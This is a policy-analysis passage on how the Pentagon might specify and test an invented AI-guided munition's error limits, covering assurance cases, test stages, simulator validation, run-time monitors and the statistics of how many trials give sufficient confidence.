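An outcome requirement is useful only if people launch the same weapon they tested. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that systems able to learn in real time "almost certainly cannot" undergo the testing that fielding requires. The example munition avoids this objection because its classifier is frozen.

### A written claim for the example munition

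The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. The argument breaks a general claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The table does this for the claim that the munition functions as anticipated. The munition and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the claim | What tests can show | What people still have to judge |
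|---|---|---|
| Envelope: a trained operator launches the munition by day, over open country without snow, with at least 2 km of visibility. At least half the vehicles in the area are enemy armor and none are friendly. The enemy may use nets, decoys and jamming. | How it performs in the conditions tried, including the worst ones allowed | Whether the list covers the conditions that matter, and whether a real search area fits it |
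| Targets: it attacks only the tanks, troop carriers and self-propelled guns on an attached list, and never wrecks. | Whether it attacks each listed type and spares similar-looking vehicles | Which vehicles belong on the list, and how damaged a wreck is |
| Error limit: it strikes anything else in at most 1 of 100 engagements. | The rate in trials, with a margin of uncertainty | How much confidence is enough |
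| Harm limit: it strikes a civilian vehicle or a bystander in at most 1 of 1,000 engagements. | How often it dives at dummies and at simulated civilians | Whether that risk is acceptable |
| Time and area: it strikes only inside the area the operator set, and within 30 minutes of launch. | Nearly all of it, from clocks and position records | Whether the chosen area and time suit the mission |
| When unsure: if the classifier's score for the target falls below 0.95 during the dive, it breaks off. If it has found no target after 30 minutes, it disarms and lands. | Whether it breaks off and disarms on cue | Whether a low score is a reliable sign of doubt |
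| Usefulness: it finds and strikes a listed vehicle in at least 70 of 100 flights. | The success rate in trials | Whether that is worth the cost and risk |

The last row is there because a munition that never attacks would satisfy all the limits on error and harm.

The envelope includes the mix of vehicles because the error limit depends on it. Say that the area holds A armored vehicles and N others, that the classifier recognizes a share r of the armored ones, and that it mistakes a share f of the others for armor. To keep things simple, assume that a munition attacks every vehicle the classifier picks out. The share of strikes that go wrong is then

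fN / (fN + rA)

With 100 armored vehicles, 100 others and r = 0.9, the munitions make 90 correct strikes. To stay within the limit of 1 in 100, the classifier can mistake at most about 1 ordinary vehicle in 110 for an armored one. Near a town with 10 armored vehicles and 1,000 others, the munitions make 9 correct strikes, and the classifier can mistake at most about 1 ordinary vehicle in 11,000. The same classifier could easily stay within the limit in the first setting and exceed it near the town. A laboratory result such as "98 percent of pictures correct" is therefore of little use for judging whether the munitions will stay within the limit unless the mix of vehicles is also known.

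The row on doubt is the hardest to test in full. Testers can confirm that the munition breaks off when the score drops below 0.95, but not that every unfamiliar object will produce a low score, because a network can give a high probability to the wrong label. A tractor with a long pipe on its roof might score 0.99 as a tank. The time and area limits don't have this problem, because ordinary code can enforce them regardless of the classifier's output.

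Several rows depend on the operator, who has to know whether there is snow on the ground and whether friendly tanks are nearby. The Department of Defense notes that testers will need the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" restated as a "testable hypothesis". For the munition, one hypothesis might be that trained operators refuse to launch in at least 19 of 20 scenarios outside the envelope. A trial could test this, but it couldn't determine whether 19 is enough, or whether deciding about an area is an appropriate level of judgment when the munition selects the vehicle.

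An assurance case should also list possible *defeaters*, facts that would undermine the argument. For instance, if all the wrecks in the trials were burnt-out vehicles of the same model, the results would be weak evidence that the munition does not attack wrecks in general.

### Who writes the requirements for the AI

Someone in the Pentagon has to write or approve a claim like this one. As section 2 described, the Department of Defense assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee testable requirements for a weapon's non-AI parts, and to work with the CDAO on testable requirements for the ethical principles. The munition's non-AI parts include the engine, the radio, the warhead and the code that enforces the time limit.

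The classifier's share of the error limit falls between these two duties. It isn't a non-AI element, and it is a performance requirement more than an ethical one. Several officials have duties that come close:

- The under secretary oversees metrics for developmental testing and reliability assessment, with particular attention to unintended engagements. The "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" from section 2 may not mean a threshold for each weapon, because the phrase appears in a sentence about research priorities.
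- The CDAO issues guidance on testing AI in weapons.
- The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements, including *key performance parameters*, the most important targets a new weapon has to meet.
- The military services design and test the weapons.

The best argument that the CDAO shares responsibility for the error limit is that AI must be "reliable", and a limit on wrong strikes could count as a way to implement that principle. But the Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that measures for the principles "are not well established". The guidebook also lists only four of the directive's five principles, leaving out "equitable".

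The Joint Staff's process doesn't clearly fill the gap either. The guidebook describes four mandatory performance parameters, which cover force protection, survivability, sustainment and energy. None concerns whether a weapon picks the right target, so a program has to add that requirement itself. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the Joint Staff's process in January 2026. The 2023 directive still refers to the old process's manual.

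In practice, the service that buys the munition would probably write the classifier's performance requirement, with help from its test team. The Department of Defense's manual instructs that team to help choose performance metrics for AI models. No senior official outside the service has a clear duty to ensure that the requirement exists or is strict enough, although three of them can object during the senior review. The 2012 directive, by contrast, gave one under secretary principal oversight of standards for testing, safety and reliability, without distinguishing AI from other components.

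A reorganization has since narrowed the gap. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary of Defense moved the CDAO, who had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). That under secretary now supervises both sides of the division and could assign the missing duty without a new directive.

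Hegseth has also told this official to set up the Barrier Removal Board described in section 2. The office best placed to insist on a strict error limit for the munition's classifier is therefore also responsible for removing obstacles to fielding the munition.

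## The tests in order, from laboratory to operational trial

Testing has to supply the evidence for the written claim set out for the example munition in Section 3. The tests begin with the classifier alone on a computer and end with soldiers launching complete munitions. Cheap tests can cover many situations but simplify all of them, while more realistic tests cost so much that a program can run only a few. The Department of Defense therefore warns in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that no single method can supply enough evidence.

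### The rules for testing

The guidance has two layers, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. Instructions and manuals set out what a program must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. These documents matter most for the munition:

- The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) contains the general rules and those for developmental testing.
- The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) replaced the older instruction's rules on operational testing.
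- Manual 5000.101 (2024), the manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems from section 1, concentrates on software that learns from labeled examples, as the munition's classifier does, and leaves out generative AI for now.
- The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers simulations.
- The 2025 guidebook describes methods for developmental testing.
- The CDAO's 2024 guidance covers testing AI.

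These documents cover Directive 3000.09 only briefly. Manual 5000.101 requires operational test plans to satisfy the directive "when applicable" but doesn't explain what that involves. The guidebook's summary is longer and reproduces the testing rules, but it omits the words "function as anticipated". It describes the aim as minimizing failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and it expects programs to do this by demonstrating "a rigorous systems engineering process" to the senior review. On that reading, the standard is largely procedural, but reviewers also have to look at the results, because a program could follow every step and still produce a munition that hits too many buses.

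The guidance was current in 2025, when CSIAC listed the 2024 documents as policy and the guidebook still relied on Instruction 5000.89. It is unconfirmed whether all of it remained in force in December 2026. CSIAC's slides show a future policy that appears to cover developmental testing. The department has also continued to add manuals, including one that Jamison (2026) reported on in March in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*.

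The Barrier Removal Board described in section 2 could probably waive much of this guidance for a particular program, but it could not waive the initial operational test that federal law requires of many programs before full-rate production.

### The test strategy

Before testing starts, the program's test team writes a test and evaluation master plan or a similar document. Instruction 5000.89 requires this plan to state the objectives and metrics, the conditions for starting and finishing each phase, the data to collect and the resources needed. A table in the plan links each program decision to the test results that should inform it. For the munition, one row might link the decision to buy the first 500 units with the rate of wrong strikes in range trials.

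Manual 5000.101 adds requirements for AI. The plan must include a *model card*, a short document on the classifier's intended uses, limitations and measured performance. The plan must also explain how testers will build and maintain their datasets. For major weapons programs, the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for tests that push a system at least to the limits of its expected use, and sometimes beyond normal operating limits.

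A plan can serve as the dated record of anticipated behavior that section 3 recommended, though it provides no evidence of how the munition actually behaves. That record can be hard to keep stable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises program offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators, since technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Each revision should go into the plan before the test that uses it.

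In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the written guidance for the Pentagon's software-buying procedure gives program offices enough to plan with. Their main case was an invented AI program that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They compared it with an invented flight-planning program that has no learned component. They traced both through the planning phase and rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

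For the AI program, only the guidance on testing was rated "explicit". Guidance on data, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight was rated partial. The testing rating also depended on the CDAO's supplementary guidance, which is more specific than the core instructions about AI metrics, criteria for variable performance, and behavior across the operating envelope. Lugo and Davis warn that offices that overlook the supplements may fall back on tests better suited to predictable software.

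These ratings are one analyst's judgments of what the documents contain, not of how well anyone tests. The November 2025 list of documents also omits Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101, so the binding rules on testing AI are probably more specific than the study suggests. The partial rating for traceability still matters, because nothing in the reviewed guidance clearly required a record linking each release to its exact data, model and software. Without such a record, the munition's testers could struggle to show which version of the classifier produced a given result.

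### Data and model checks

The first tests run the classifier on labeled pictures. The most useful are in the independent test dataset from section 1, because the developers can't tune the classifier to pictures they never see. Under Manual 5000.101, this dataset must contain some examples unlike the training data and allow for faulty inputs, such as pictures taken through a dirty lens.

Suppose the independent set has 1,000 pictures of armored vehicles and 9,000 of other vehicles. The classifier recognizes 900 of the armored vehicles and mistakes 90 of the others for armor. The manual's three basic measures then give very different impressions:

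| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all pictures with the right label | (900 + 8,910) / 10,000 = 98.1% |
| Precision | Share of "armored" labels that are right | 900 / (900 + 90) = 90.9% |
| Recall | Share of armored vehicles that the classifier finds | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |

The developer could truthfully report 98 percent accuracy even though 9 of every 100 vehicles the classifier labeled "armored" were something else. Of the three measures, precision is the closest to the munition's error limit, but it changes with the mix of pictures. If half the vehicles were armored, the lowest share that the munition's envelope permits, the formula in section 3 would give about 1.1 wrong strikes in 100, just over the limit of 1.

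Testers can also look for errors more actively. In *differential testing*, they compare the outputs of similar programs and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. For example, they could train two classifiers on the same pictures and check every vehicle that the two classify differently. *Combinatorial testing* works systematically through combinations of conditions, such as low sun with a net over the turret. *Fuzz testing* feeds the software random and unexpected inputs. All three are good at finding errors, but they don't show how often those errors will occur in use.

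This stage can measure how often the classifier mislabels pictures like those in the set, but not what the munition does with the labels. During a dive, the camera captures the same vehicle many times as the munition gets closer, and a correct label near the end might make the munition break off in time.

### Simulation

Next, testers connect the classifier to the munition's other software and test them together in simulated flight. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. A simulation that runs faster than real time can test far more of these than the few that flight trials can cover. The guidebook advises testers to use the weapon's exact software in the simulation when practical.

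The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of simple simulations and using the results to choose the more expensive tests. If the classifier nearly always recognizes tanks in the open and nearly always misses them under full netting, the team will learn little from more trials of either and should use its flights to test partly covered tanks.

This saves money, but the failure rate in those flights will differ from the failure rate in use. If the munition makes wrong strikes in 10 of 100 borderline engagements, and such engagements make up a tenth of real ones, they contribute 1 wrong strike per 100 engagements overall. That reaches the error limit before the team counts any errors in easier conditions. This calculation requires an estimate of how common each condition will be in use, which the simulation can't supply.

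In *hardware-in-the-loop* simulation, the software runs on the munition's real electronics while another computer simulates its surroundings. This can expose delays that don't appear on a desktop computer. If the munition dives at 50 meters per second and its processor takes 0.2 seconds to classify a picture, it travels 10 meters before it can react. Engineers may also have to compress or convert the classifier to fit the processor, and Manual 5000.101 requires testers to consider how that affects its performance. If the computer feeds pictures straight to the processor, however, the simulation does not test the munition's camera.

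### Validating the simulator

Under Manual 5000.102, simulation results can't replace required live data until the simulator has been verified, validated and accredited. Verification establishes that it works as its designers specified, and validation compares it with the real world. Accreditation is the official decision that it is good enough for a particular use.

The work starts with a plan that sets the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty in the results is tolerable. Testers then use the simulator to predict the outcome of a live test, run the test, compare the result with the prediction and refine the simulator. Statistical analysis of the live data determines how much confidence to place in the simulated results. The organization that runs the operational test accredits the simulator, but only for the intended evaluation and the part of the operating envelope in which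 testers have validated it. The runs that count toward the evaluation take place after accreditation.

The guidebook advises testers to compare variability as well as averages. Suppose the simulated classifier gives tanks scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while the real scores range from 0.90 to 1.00. Both sets could average 0.97. But the munition breaks off when a score falls below 0.95, so the real munition would often abandon a tank, which the simulated one would never do.

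The camera images are the hardest part of the simulation to get right. The classifier responds to patterns of brightness, so a simulator can model the munition's flight perfectly and still give the classifier unrealistic images. If the developers trained the classifier partly on synthetic images from the same software, it may have learned to recognize the smooth surface that the software gives every tank. It would then do very well in the simulator and fail on real tanks covered in dust and rust. A classifier trained on real photographs can also pass too easily if the simulator leaves out glare, motion blur and clutter.

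The Department of Defense uses the common term "reality gap" for this kind of mismatch. More simulated flights don't close it. The true error rate outdoors can be written as

e(real) = e(sim) + Δ

where Δ is the difference that the simulator's mistakes cause. A million runs can pin down e(sim) very precisely, but they provide no information about Δ. If the simulated rate is 0.2 percent and Δ is 3 percentage points, the munition exceeds its error limit threefold.

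Testers can find Δ only by comparing simulated pictures with real ones. They could photograph a tank on a range from the air, recreate the scene in the simulator and run the classifier on both pictures. Similar scores across many such pairs would support relying on the simulator for those vehicles and conditions. They would give little reason to rely on it for snow or an unfamiliar tank, which it might render badly.

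### Range trials

On the range, the developmental testers control what the munition encounters and know where every vehicle is, so they can check whether each dive was the correct choice. The munition destroys itself in use, so they might begin with a reusable drone that carries the same camera and software but no warhead. The guidebook encourages such substitutes and describes a progression from small, cheap aircraft to complex ones. It also warns that results from a substitute may not apply to the final platform. For example, a drone that vibrates less than the munition would give the classifier sharper pictures.

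Testers should also record the software's internal state during each flight, a practice the guidebook calls *cognitive instrumentation*. If the munition dives at a tractor, the recordings can help testers determine whether the camera, the classifier or the code that chose the target was at fault, though they may not reveal why the classifier gave the tractor a high score.

Hazard analysis before the flights can find problems that component tests miss. The guidebook describes a case that Bowers and Thomas reported in 2023, in which a neural network controlled an uncrewed aircraft. Experts applied *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, a method for finding how each command in a system could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or didn't come at all. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical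 issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some of the issues were unclear handovers between the human and the software, which testing the network alone could not have revealed.

Range trials show how the complete munition behaves in real light and weather, and provide the live data for validating the simulator. According to the guidebook, when live results contradict the simulation, it is usually because the simulator's models or assumptions are flawed. The team then has to fix the simulator and repeat the affected runs.

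Range tests rarely include enough flights to settle a claim about 1 engagement in 100 (section 5 gives the numbers). Conditions on the range also repeat. If the same six target vehicles stand on the same dry ground all month, 60 flights test the weapon in far fewer than 60 different situations.

### The operational test

Soldiers replace the engineers in the operational test. Instruction 5000.98 requires the test to use a weapon that represents what troops will receive, properly trained operators, and conditions that include relevant extremes of weather and the threats expected during the weapon's life. Scenarios must be based on how the force plans to use the weapon. In a test of the munition, a platoon might have to use outdated intelligence to find an enemy column, choose a search area, and launch under jamming.

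Manual 5000.101 requires testers to measure how often an AI-enabled system does its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. They must also evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. A platoon that sees a munition circling a farm might assume that it has found a hidden tank, when its classifier is actually failing to identify a row of tractors. Earlier tests with engineers could easily miss this problem, because engineers know how the classifier tends to fail.

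The test team doesn't have to repeat everything from earlier stages. Instruction 5000.98 lets it use data from developmental tests and exercises if the data meet criteria for suitability. The team must also check whether later changes to the hardware or software have made earlier data unsuitable. For example, if the developers retrained the classifier after the range trials, the data from those flights came from a different model.

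This test comes closest to the "realistic operational environments" in the standard, but it is still staged. Testers cannot put real civilians in front of an armed munition, so they use dummies, empty vehicles or simulated people. The guidebook describes operational tests as among the most accurate, but also expensive, slow and unable to cover many circumstances. A successful trial is strong evidence about the scenarios tested, but weaker evidence about the rest of the weapon's operating envelope.

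### The evaluation report

The tests end with a report on whether the weapon is operationally *effective*, *suitable*, *survivable* and *lethal*. Roughly, these terms mean that it accomplishes its mission, troops can use and maintain it, it withstands attack, and it does the intended damage. For programs on the Pentagon's oversight list, the DOT&E writes an independent report, which also goes to the congressional defense committees.

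None of the four terms means the same as "functions as anticipated". Suppose the munition strikes listed vehicles in 80 of 100 flights, above its target of 70, but 3 of every 100 engagements hit something else. An evaluator could reasonably call it effective and lethal even though it exceeds its error limit. The report can support a finding on the standard only if it gives the error rates separately and compares them with the rates the program anticipated.

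Manual 5000.101 helps somewhat by requiring testers to document unexpected outcomes and emergent behavior. The officials who apply the directive (see section 7) can use this record, but they also need to know how many surprises the tests could have detected.

### Assurance cases

By this point, the evidence for the munition consists of picture scores, simulated flights, range trials and soldiers' mistakes. An assurance case, the structured argument introduced in section 3, connects them. The argument for the error limit might have four steps:

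1. The classifier's error rates on independent pictures are low enough.
2. The simulator reproduces those errors and their effect on the complete munition.
3. The simulated and live conditions represent the operating envelope.
4. Operators keep the munition inside that envelope.

Each step needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately. The reviewer can see that evidence for the fourth step is missing even when the program has hundreds of pages of evidence for the other three.

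The strongest objection is that a well-organized argument can look much more certain than it is. The guidebook concedes that overall confidence in a case is hard to assess when it depends on subjective judgments. If the four steps were independent and each were 95 percent likely to hold, the chance that all four held would be only about 81 percent (0.95⁴), and the 95 percent figures would often be judgments themselves. The people who write the case also usually want the weapon to pass, so they may not look hard for evidence against it.

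That objection is convincing against using an assurance case to measure "sufficient confidence", but less so against using one to organize a review. Officials have to combine the same evidence anyway, and without a written argument they would do it in their heads. Having an independent team look for defeaters would also reduce the bias, though the team would still have to judge how much each one matters.

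### Run-time monitors

Tests take place before use, but a *run-time monitor* works during the flight. This separate component compares the weapon's behavior with fixed limits and can override the rest of the software. The guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning the same inputs always produce the same response. The monitor could check the time and the munition's position several times a second. If the munition left its search area or flew for more than 30 minutes, the monitor would block the attack and make the munition disarm and land.

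Such a monitor can be a short piece of ordinary code, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than a neural network. It can enforce the time and area limits regardless of the classifier, provided that the clock, position readings and controls work (section 3). Engineers should keep the monitor's code separate from other software so that changes elsewhere don't affect it.

The guidebook goes further, arguing that when a weapon carries a validated monitor, "the strength of evidence required for certification is relaxed", because the monitor will intervene if the system leaves its safe limits. But many serious errors occur inside those limits. If the munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in daylight, within the search area and after 10 minutes, every reading is normal. To prevent the strike, the monitor would have to recognize the bus, so it would need its own classifier, with the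 same training and testing problems as the first.

The guidebook calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge". For the munition, the relaxation makes sense for evidence about time and area, but not for evidence about target recognition, where a simple monitor adds almost no protection.

A monitor can also cause failures. A faulty position reading could make it cancel a correct attack, and a command to break off in the last second of a dive could send an armed munition into whatever is beside the target. The test team therefore has to include the monitor in the simulations and flights, introducing faults and triggering interventions at every stage of the dive.

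## How much testing gives sufficient confidence

The amount of testing a weapon needs depends on the highest error rate its users will accept and how confident they want to be that the true rate is lower. Directive 3000.09 specifies neither. Supporting the example munition's limit of 1 wrong strike in 100 engagements (section 3) with 95% confidence would take about 300 error-free trials.

### No published threshold

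The Department of Defense bases the rigor of testing on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. A munition with a warhead should therefore need stronger evidence than a weapon that only jams radios, but the directive has no scale for converting consequences into a number of trials.

The directive comes closest to giving a number in the phrase "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" (section 2). A search for that phrase found no published thresholds as of early December 2026, though some could exist in classified or internal documents.

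Later guidance leaves the choice to each program. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires an assessment of how much testing the risks call for, and test organizations define their own criteria for an adequate test. One suggested criterion is how much the test data differ from the training data. DoD's guidebook on autonomous systems advises programs to document their risk tolerance before deployment, again without proposing values.

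Programs have no common method for setting their own confidence thresholds, though a single threshold for every weapon would make little sense. Two programs could test identical munitions, get identical results, and disagree about whether the confidence was sufficient.

### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon makes a wrong strike with probability p in each engagement, and the engagements are independent of one another. The probability that it gets through n engagements without a wrong strike is

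(1 − p)ⁿ

Once this falls below 0.05, a weapon with error rate p would survive the test less than one time in 20. If the weapon does survive, testers can rule out an error rate of p or higher at 95 percent confidence. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

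| Error rate to rule out | Error-free engagements at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

With 95 percent confidence, a weapon whose error rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The chance that a weapon that passes is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

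The 95 percent confidence level is a convention that the directive does not require. Showing that the error rate is at most 1 percent takes 161 error-free engagements at 80 percent confidence and 459 at 99 percent. A program could defend either level as "sufficient", although the second test is nearly three times as long.

The formula also assumes that the trials represent real use (see section 6) and that each one provides new information. Repeated attacks on the same few vehicles don't. If a team flies 300 dives, 50 at each of six vehicles, and the results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction gives an effective sample of

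300 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 28

The team would have paid for 300 dives and learned about as much as it would from 28 independent ones.

### The numbers for the example munition

Testers need 299 engagements without a wrong strike to show with 95 percent confidence that the munition meets its 1 percent error limit. They need 473 engagements if the test plan allows one wrong strike, and 628 if it allows two. Some flights end without an engagement, so a munition that finds and strikes something in 80 of 100 flights would need about 374 flights to complete 299 engagements.

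The other limits from section 3 require very different amounts of testing, so a program can show that its weapon is useful long before it can show that the weapon is safe. The harm limit is at most 1 strike on a civilian vehicle or bystander in 1,000 engagements, and showing that a weapon meets it takes 2,995 engagements without such a strike. Nine successes in a row are enough to support the claim that the munition succeeds in at least 70 of 100 flights, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.04.

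A munition that meets the limit can easily fail these tests. The table gives the chance of passing for three true error rates.

| True error rate | No errors in 299 engagements | At most one error in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (at the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

A munition with half the permitted error rate would fail the 299-engagement test almost four times in five. The test would need around 1,900 engagements, with up to 12 errors allowed, to give that munition about an 80 percent chance of passing while still passing a munition at the limit only 5 percent of the time. Without a test that large, the developer has to build a munition with an error rate several times lower than the limit, or officials have to accept a greater risk of approving a bad one.

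### What live shots can support

Public figures on how many live shots programs can afford are scarce, and Manual 5000.101 sets no minimum. The affordable number depends heavily on the weapon's price. If the example munition cost $100,000, the munitions for the 374 flights would cost $37 million, and those for testing the harm limit the same way would cost about $374 million. A program that could afford 30 live engagements and saw no errors could rule out only error rates above 9.5 percent. With 60, it could rule out rates above 4.9 percent, which is still nearly five times the 1 percent limit.

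The reusable drone described in section 4 makes testing to the 1 percent limit more realistic. At a hypothetical $2,000 a flight, 374 flights would cost about $750,000. The results would count toward the limit only if they also applied to the munition.

In its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, considers current test processes "generally adequate" for software that looks for major combat vehicles. It reasons that such vehicles and the sensors change slowly, training data are available for different environments, and testers can measure rates of correct identification and false alarms.

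That assessment is reasonable for the classifier alone, which testers can run on thousands of pictures in an afternoon. It is less reassuring for the complete munition, whose error rate may be measurable but too expensive to measure precisely.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Simulation can supply many extra engagements, but testers still have to measure how far it departs from reality (section 4). Suppose simulation puts the munition's error rate at 0.3 percent. To show that the real rate is below 1 percent, testers would have to establish that fewer than 0.7 percent of engagements go wrong in live tests but right in simulation. If they compared only hits and wrong strikes, this would take 427 matched pairs of live and simulated engagements without such a disagreement, which is more live trials than the 299 that simulation was meant to avoid.

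They could use fewer pairs by comparing measurements taken throughout each dive, such as the classifier's scores, which contain more information than the final result. But they would then have to assume that a simulator that reproduces the scores in ordinary dives also reproduces the rare errors.

**Earlier evidence** can also count. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, in which testers start with a *prior*, a statement of how likely they consider each possible error rate, and update it with new results. If they start by treating all error rates as equally likely, then after n error-free engagements the probability that the true rate is below p is

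1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

After 200 error-free engagements on the range, there would be an 87 percent chance that the munition's error rate is below its 1 percent limit. Another 98 error-free engagements in the operational test would raise this to 95 percent. Counting the earlier engagements in full assumes they are equivalent to the new ones. If engineers had retrained the classifier in between, testers might count each old engagement as half a new one, and would then need 198 more error-free engagements instead of 98. The weight of one half is a judgment, and a team under schedule pressure has a reason to choose a higher one.

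The guidebook also describes *growth curves*, which plot a measure such as incorrect decisions over time and project when the weapon will be good enough. The projections depend on future fixes working about as well as past ones, and most growth-curve models don't account for changes in the environment.

**Sequential designs** let testers decide after each result whether to continue. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) includes sequential analysis among its statistical methods. These designs shorten testing most for bad weapons. A munition that makes wrong strikes 5 percent of the time would produce its first one after 20 engagements on average, and a team that allowed no errors could stop there. But approving a munition at 95 percent confidence still takes at least 299 error-free engagements under any sequential design, because a munition at the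 1 percent limit would pass a shorter run more than 5 percent of the time.

Testers also have to set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a team plans for 299 engagements without an error, sees one error, and then extends the test to 473 because a test of that length allows one error. Each test is valid by itself, but combining them this way would pass a munition whose error rate is right at the limit about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

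**Testing where errors are likeliest** appears to reduce the number of trials the most. If the munition makes errors only when a vehicle is partly hidden, and a tenth of real engagements involve such vehicles, an overall limit of 1 percent allows an error rate of 10 percent against hidden vehicles, which 29 error-free engagements can support. The number of trials falls by a factor of ten because the team assumes that the other nine-tenths of engagements are free of errors. Testing even the weaker claim that fewer than 0.5 percent of those engagements go wrong would take 598 trials. If hidden vehicles made up 30 percent of real engagements, the same 29 trials would support an overall limit of only 3 percent.

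This approach requires testers to know where the errors are. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, doubts they can know this for complex autonomous systems. It says there are too many possible situations to test, and that they are too complex and nonlinear for standard experimental design to guarantee adequate coverage. The munition is simpler than the systems IDA describes, which build a model of the world and devise their own courses of action. But its classifier has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it could misidentify even an ordinary tractor in good light.

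### Very low failure rates

The argument that testing cannot support some reliability claims comes from research on aircraft software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli set it out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need about 340 years.

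Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and testers cannot show that for such rare failures without the same impossible amount of testing.

The objection applies to learned components too. Suppose the munition carried two classifiers and attacked only when both identified an armored vehicle, and each mistook 1 in 100 ordinary vehicles for armor. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1 in 10,000 ordinary vehicles. If the second classifier repeated a fifth of the first one's errors, perhaps because both had learned from similar pictures, both would be wrong about 1 in 500.

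Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if people start with little knowledge about a program and it then runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. The equivalent formula for the munition, again treating all error rates as equally likely at the start, gives the chance that the next m engagements are error-free after n error-free trials:

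(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A munition that passed the 299-engagement test would have about a 50 percent chance of completing its next 299 engagements without a wrong strike. If the army used 3,000 of them, the chance of no wrong strikes would be about 9 percent. A stronger prior would improve these odds, but the extra confidence would come from the prior, not the test.

A well-funded test program can verify the munition's limits to a rate of 1 in 100, and might reach 1 in 1,000 if most of the flights are cheap. But these results mean that testing alone can't support a claim such as "fewer than one attack on a hospital in a million engagements".

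The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many high-consequence failures are very infrequent. It recommends continued testing and monitoring after fielding. Monitoring can catch some of these failures, but by then the first one may have harmed someone. The standard also calls for sufficient confidence from testing and training.

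### Probabilistic verification of vision-based systems

Another approach is to measure the uncertain part of a system and calculate how it affects the rest. In the munition, engineers know how the controls respond to a label and how the airframe responds to the controls. The main uncertainty is how often the classifier gives the wrong label.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, developed a method of this kind with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It applies to a system in which a neural network estimates the system's state from camera pictures and a known controller acts on the estimate. The method has three steps:

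1. *Abstraction.* From recorded runs, they estimate how often the network gives each answer in each situation. They express each frequency as a range, such as 0 to 2 percent, to allow for limited data. The result is a simplified model of the whole system, called an interval Markov decision process, whose ranges should contain the system's true behavior with a stated confidence.
2. *Verification.* A program called a model checker searches these ranges for the worst case. It calculates a minimum probability, 1 − β, that the system meets a safety requirement.
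3. *Validation.* They collect data in a new environment and use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the system's behavior there still falls within the ranges.

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system meets the requirement in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges are more likely to include a new environment, but they weaken the safety guarantee because the worst case they cover is worse.

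For the munition, suppose the safety calculation allows the classifier to mistake up to 2 percent of buses for armored vehicles. In a new region, testers photograph 150 different buses. If the classifier gets them all right, and the testers considered all error rates equally likely beforehand, there is a 95 percent chance that its error rate is at most 2 percent. If it gets five wrong, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and testers can't be confident that the safety calculation applies in that region. The figure of 150 again comes from the rule of three (3/0.02). This test requires nearly as many observations as before, but each uses a photograph instead of a munition.

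Peper and colleagues tried the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a simulated car must build momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from pictures, while the controller received its true speed. The method gave tight bounds on safety, and its validation step reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones. Earlier methods offered no guarantee once the pictures changed in this way.

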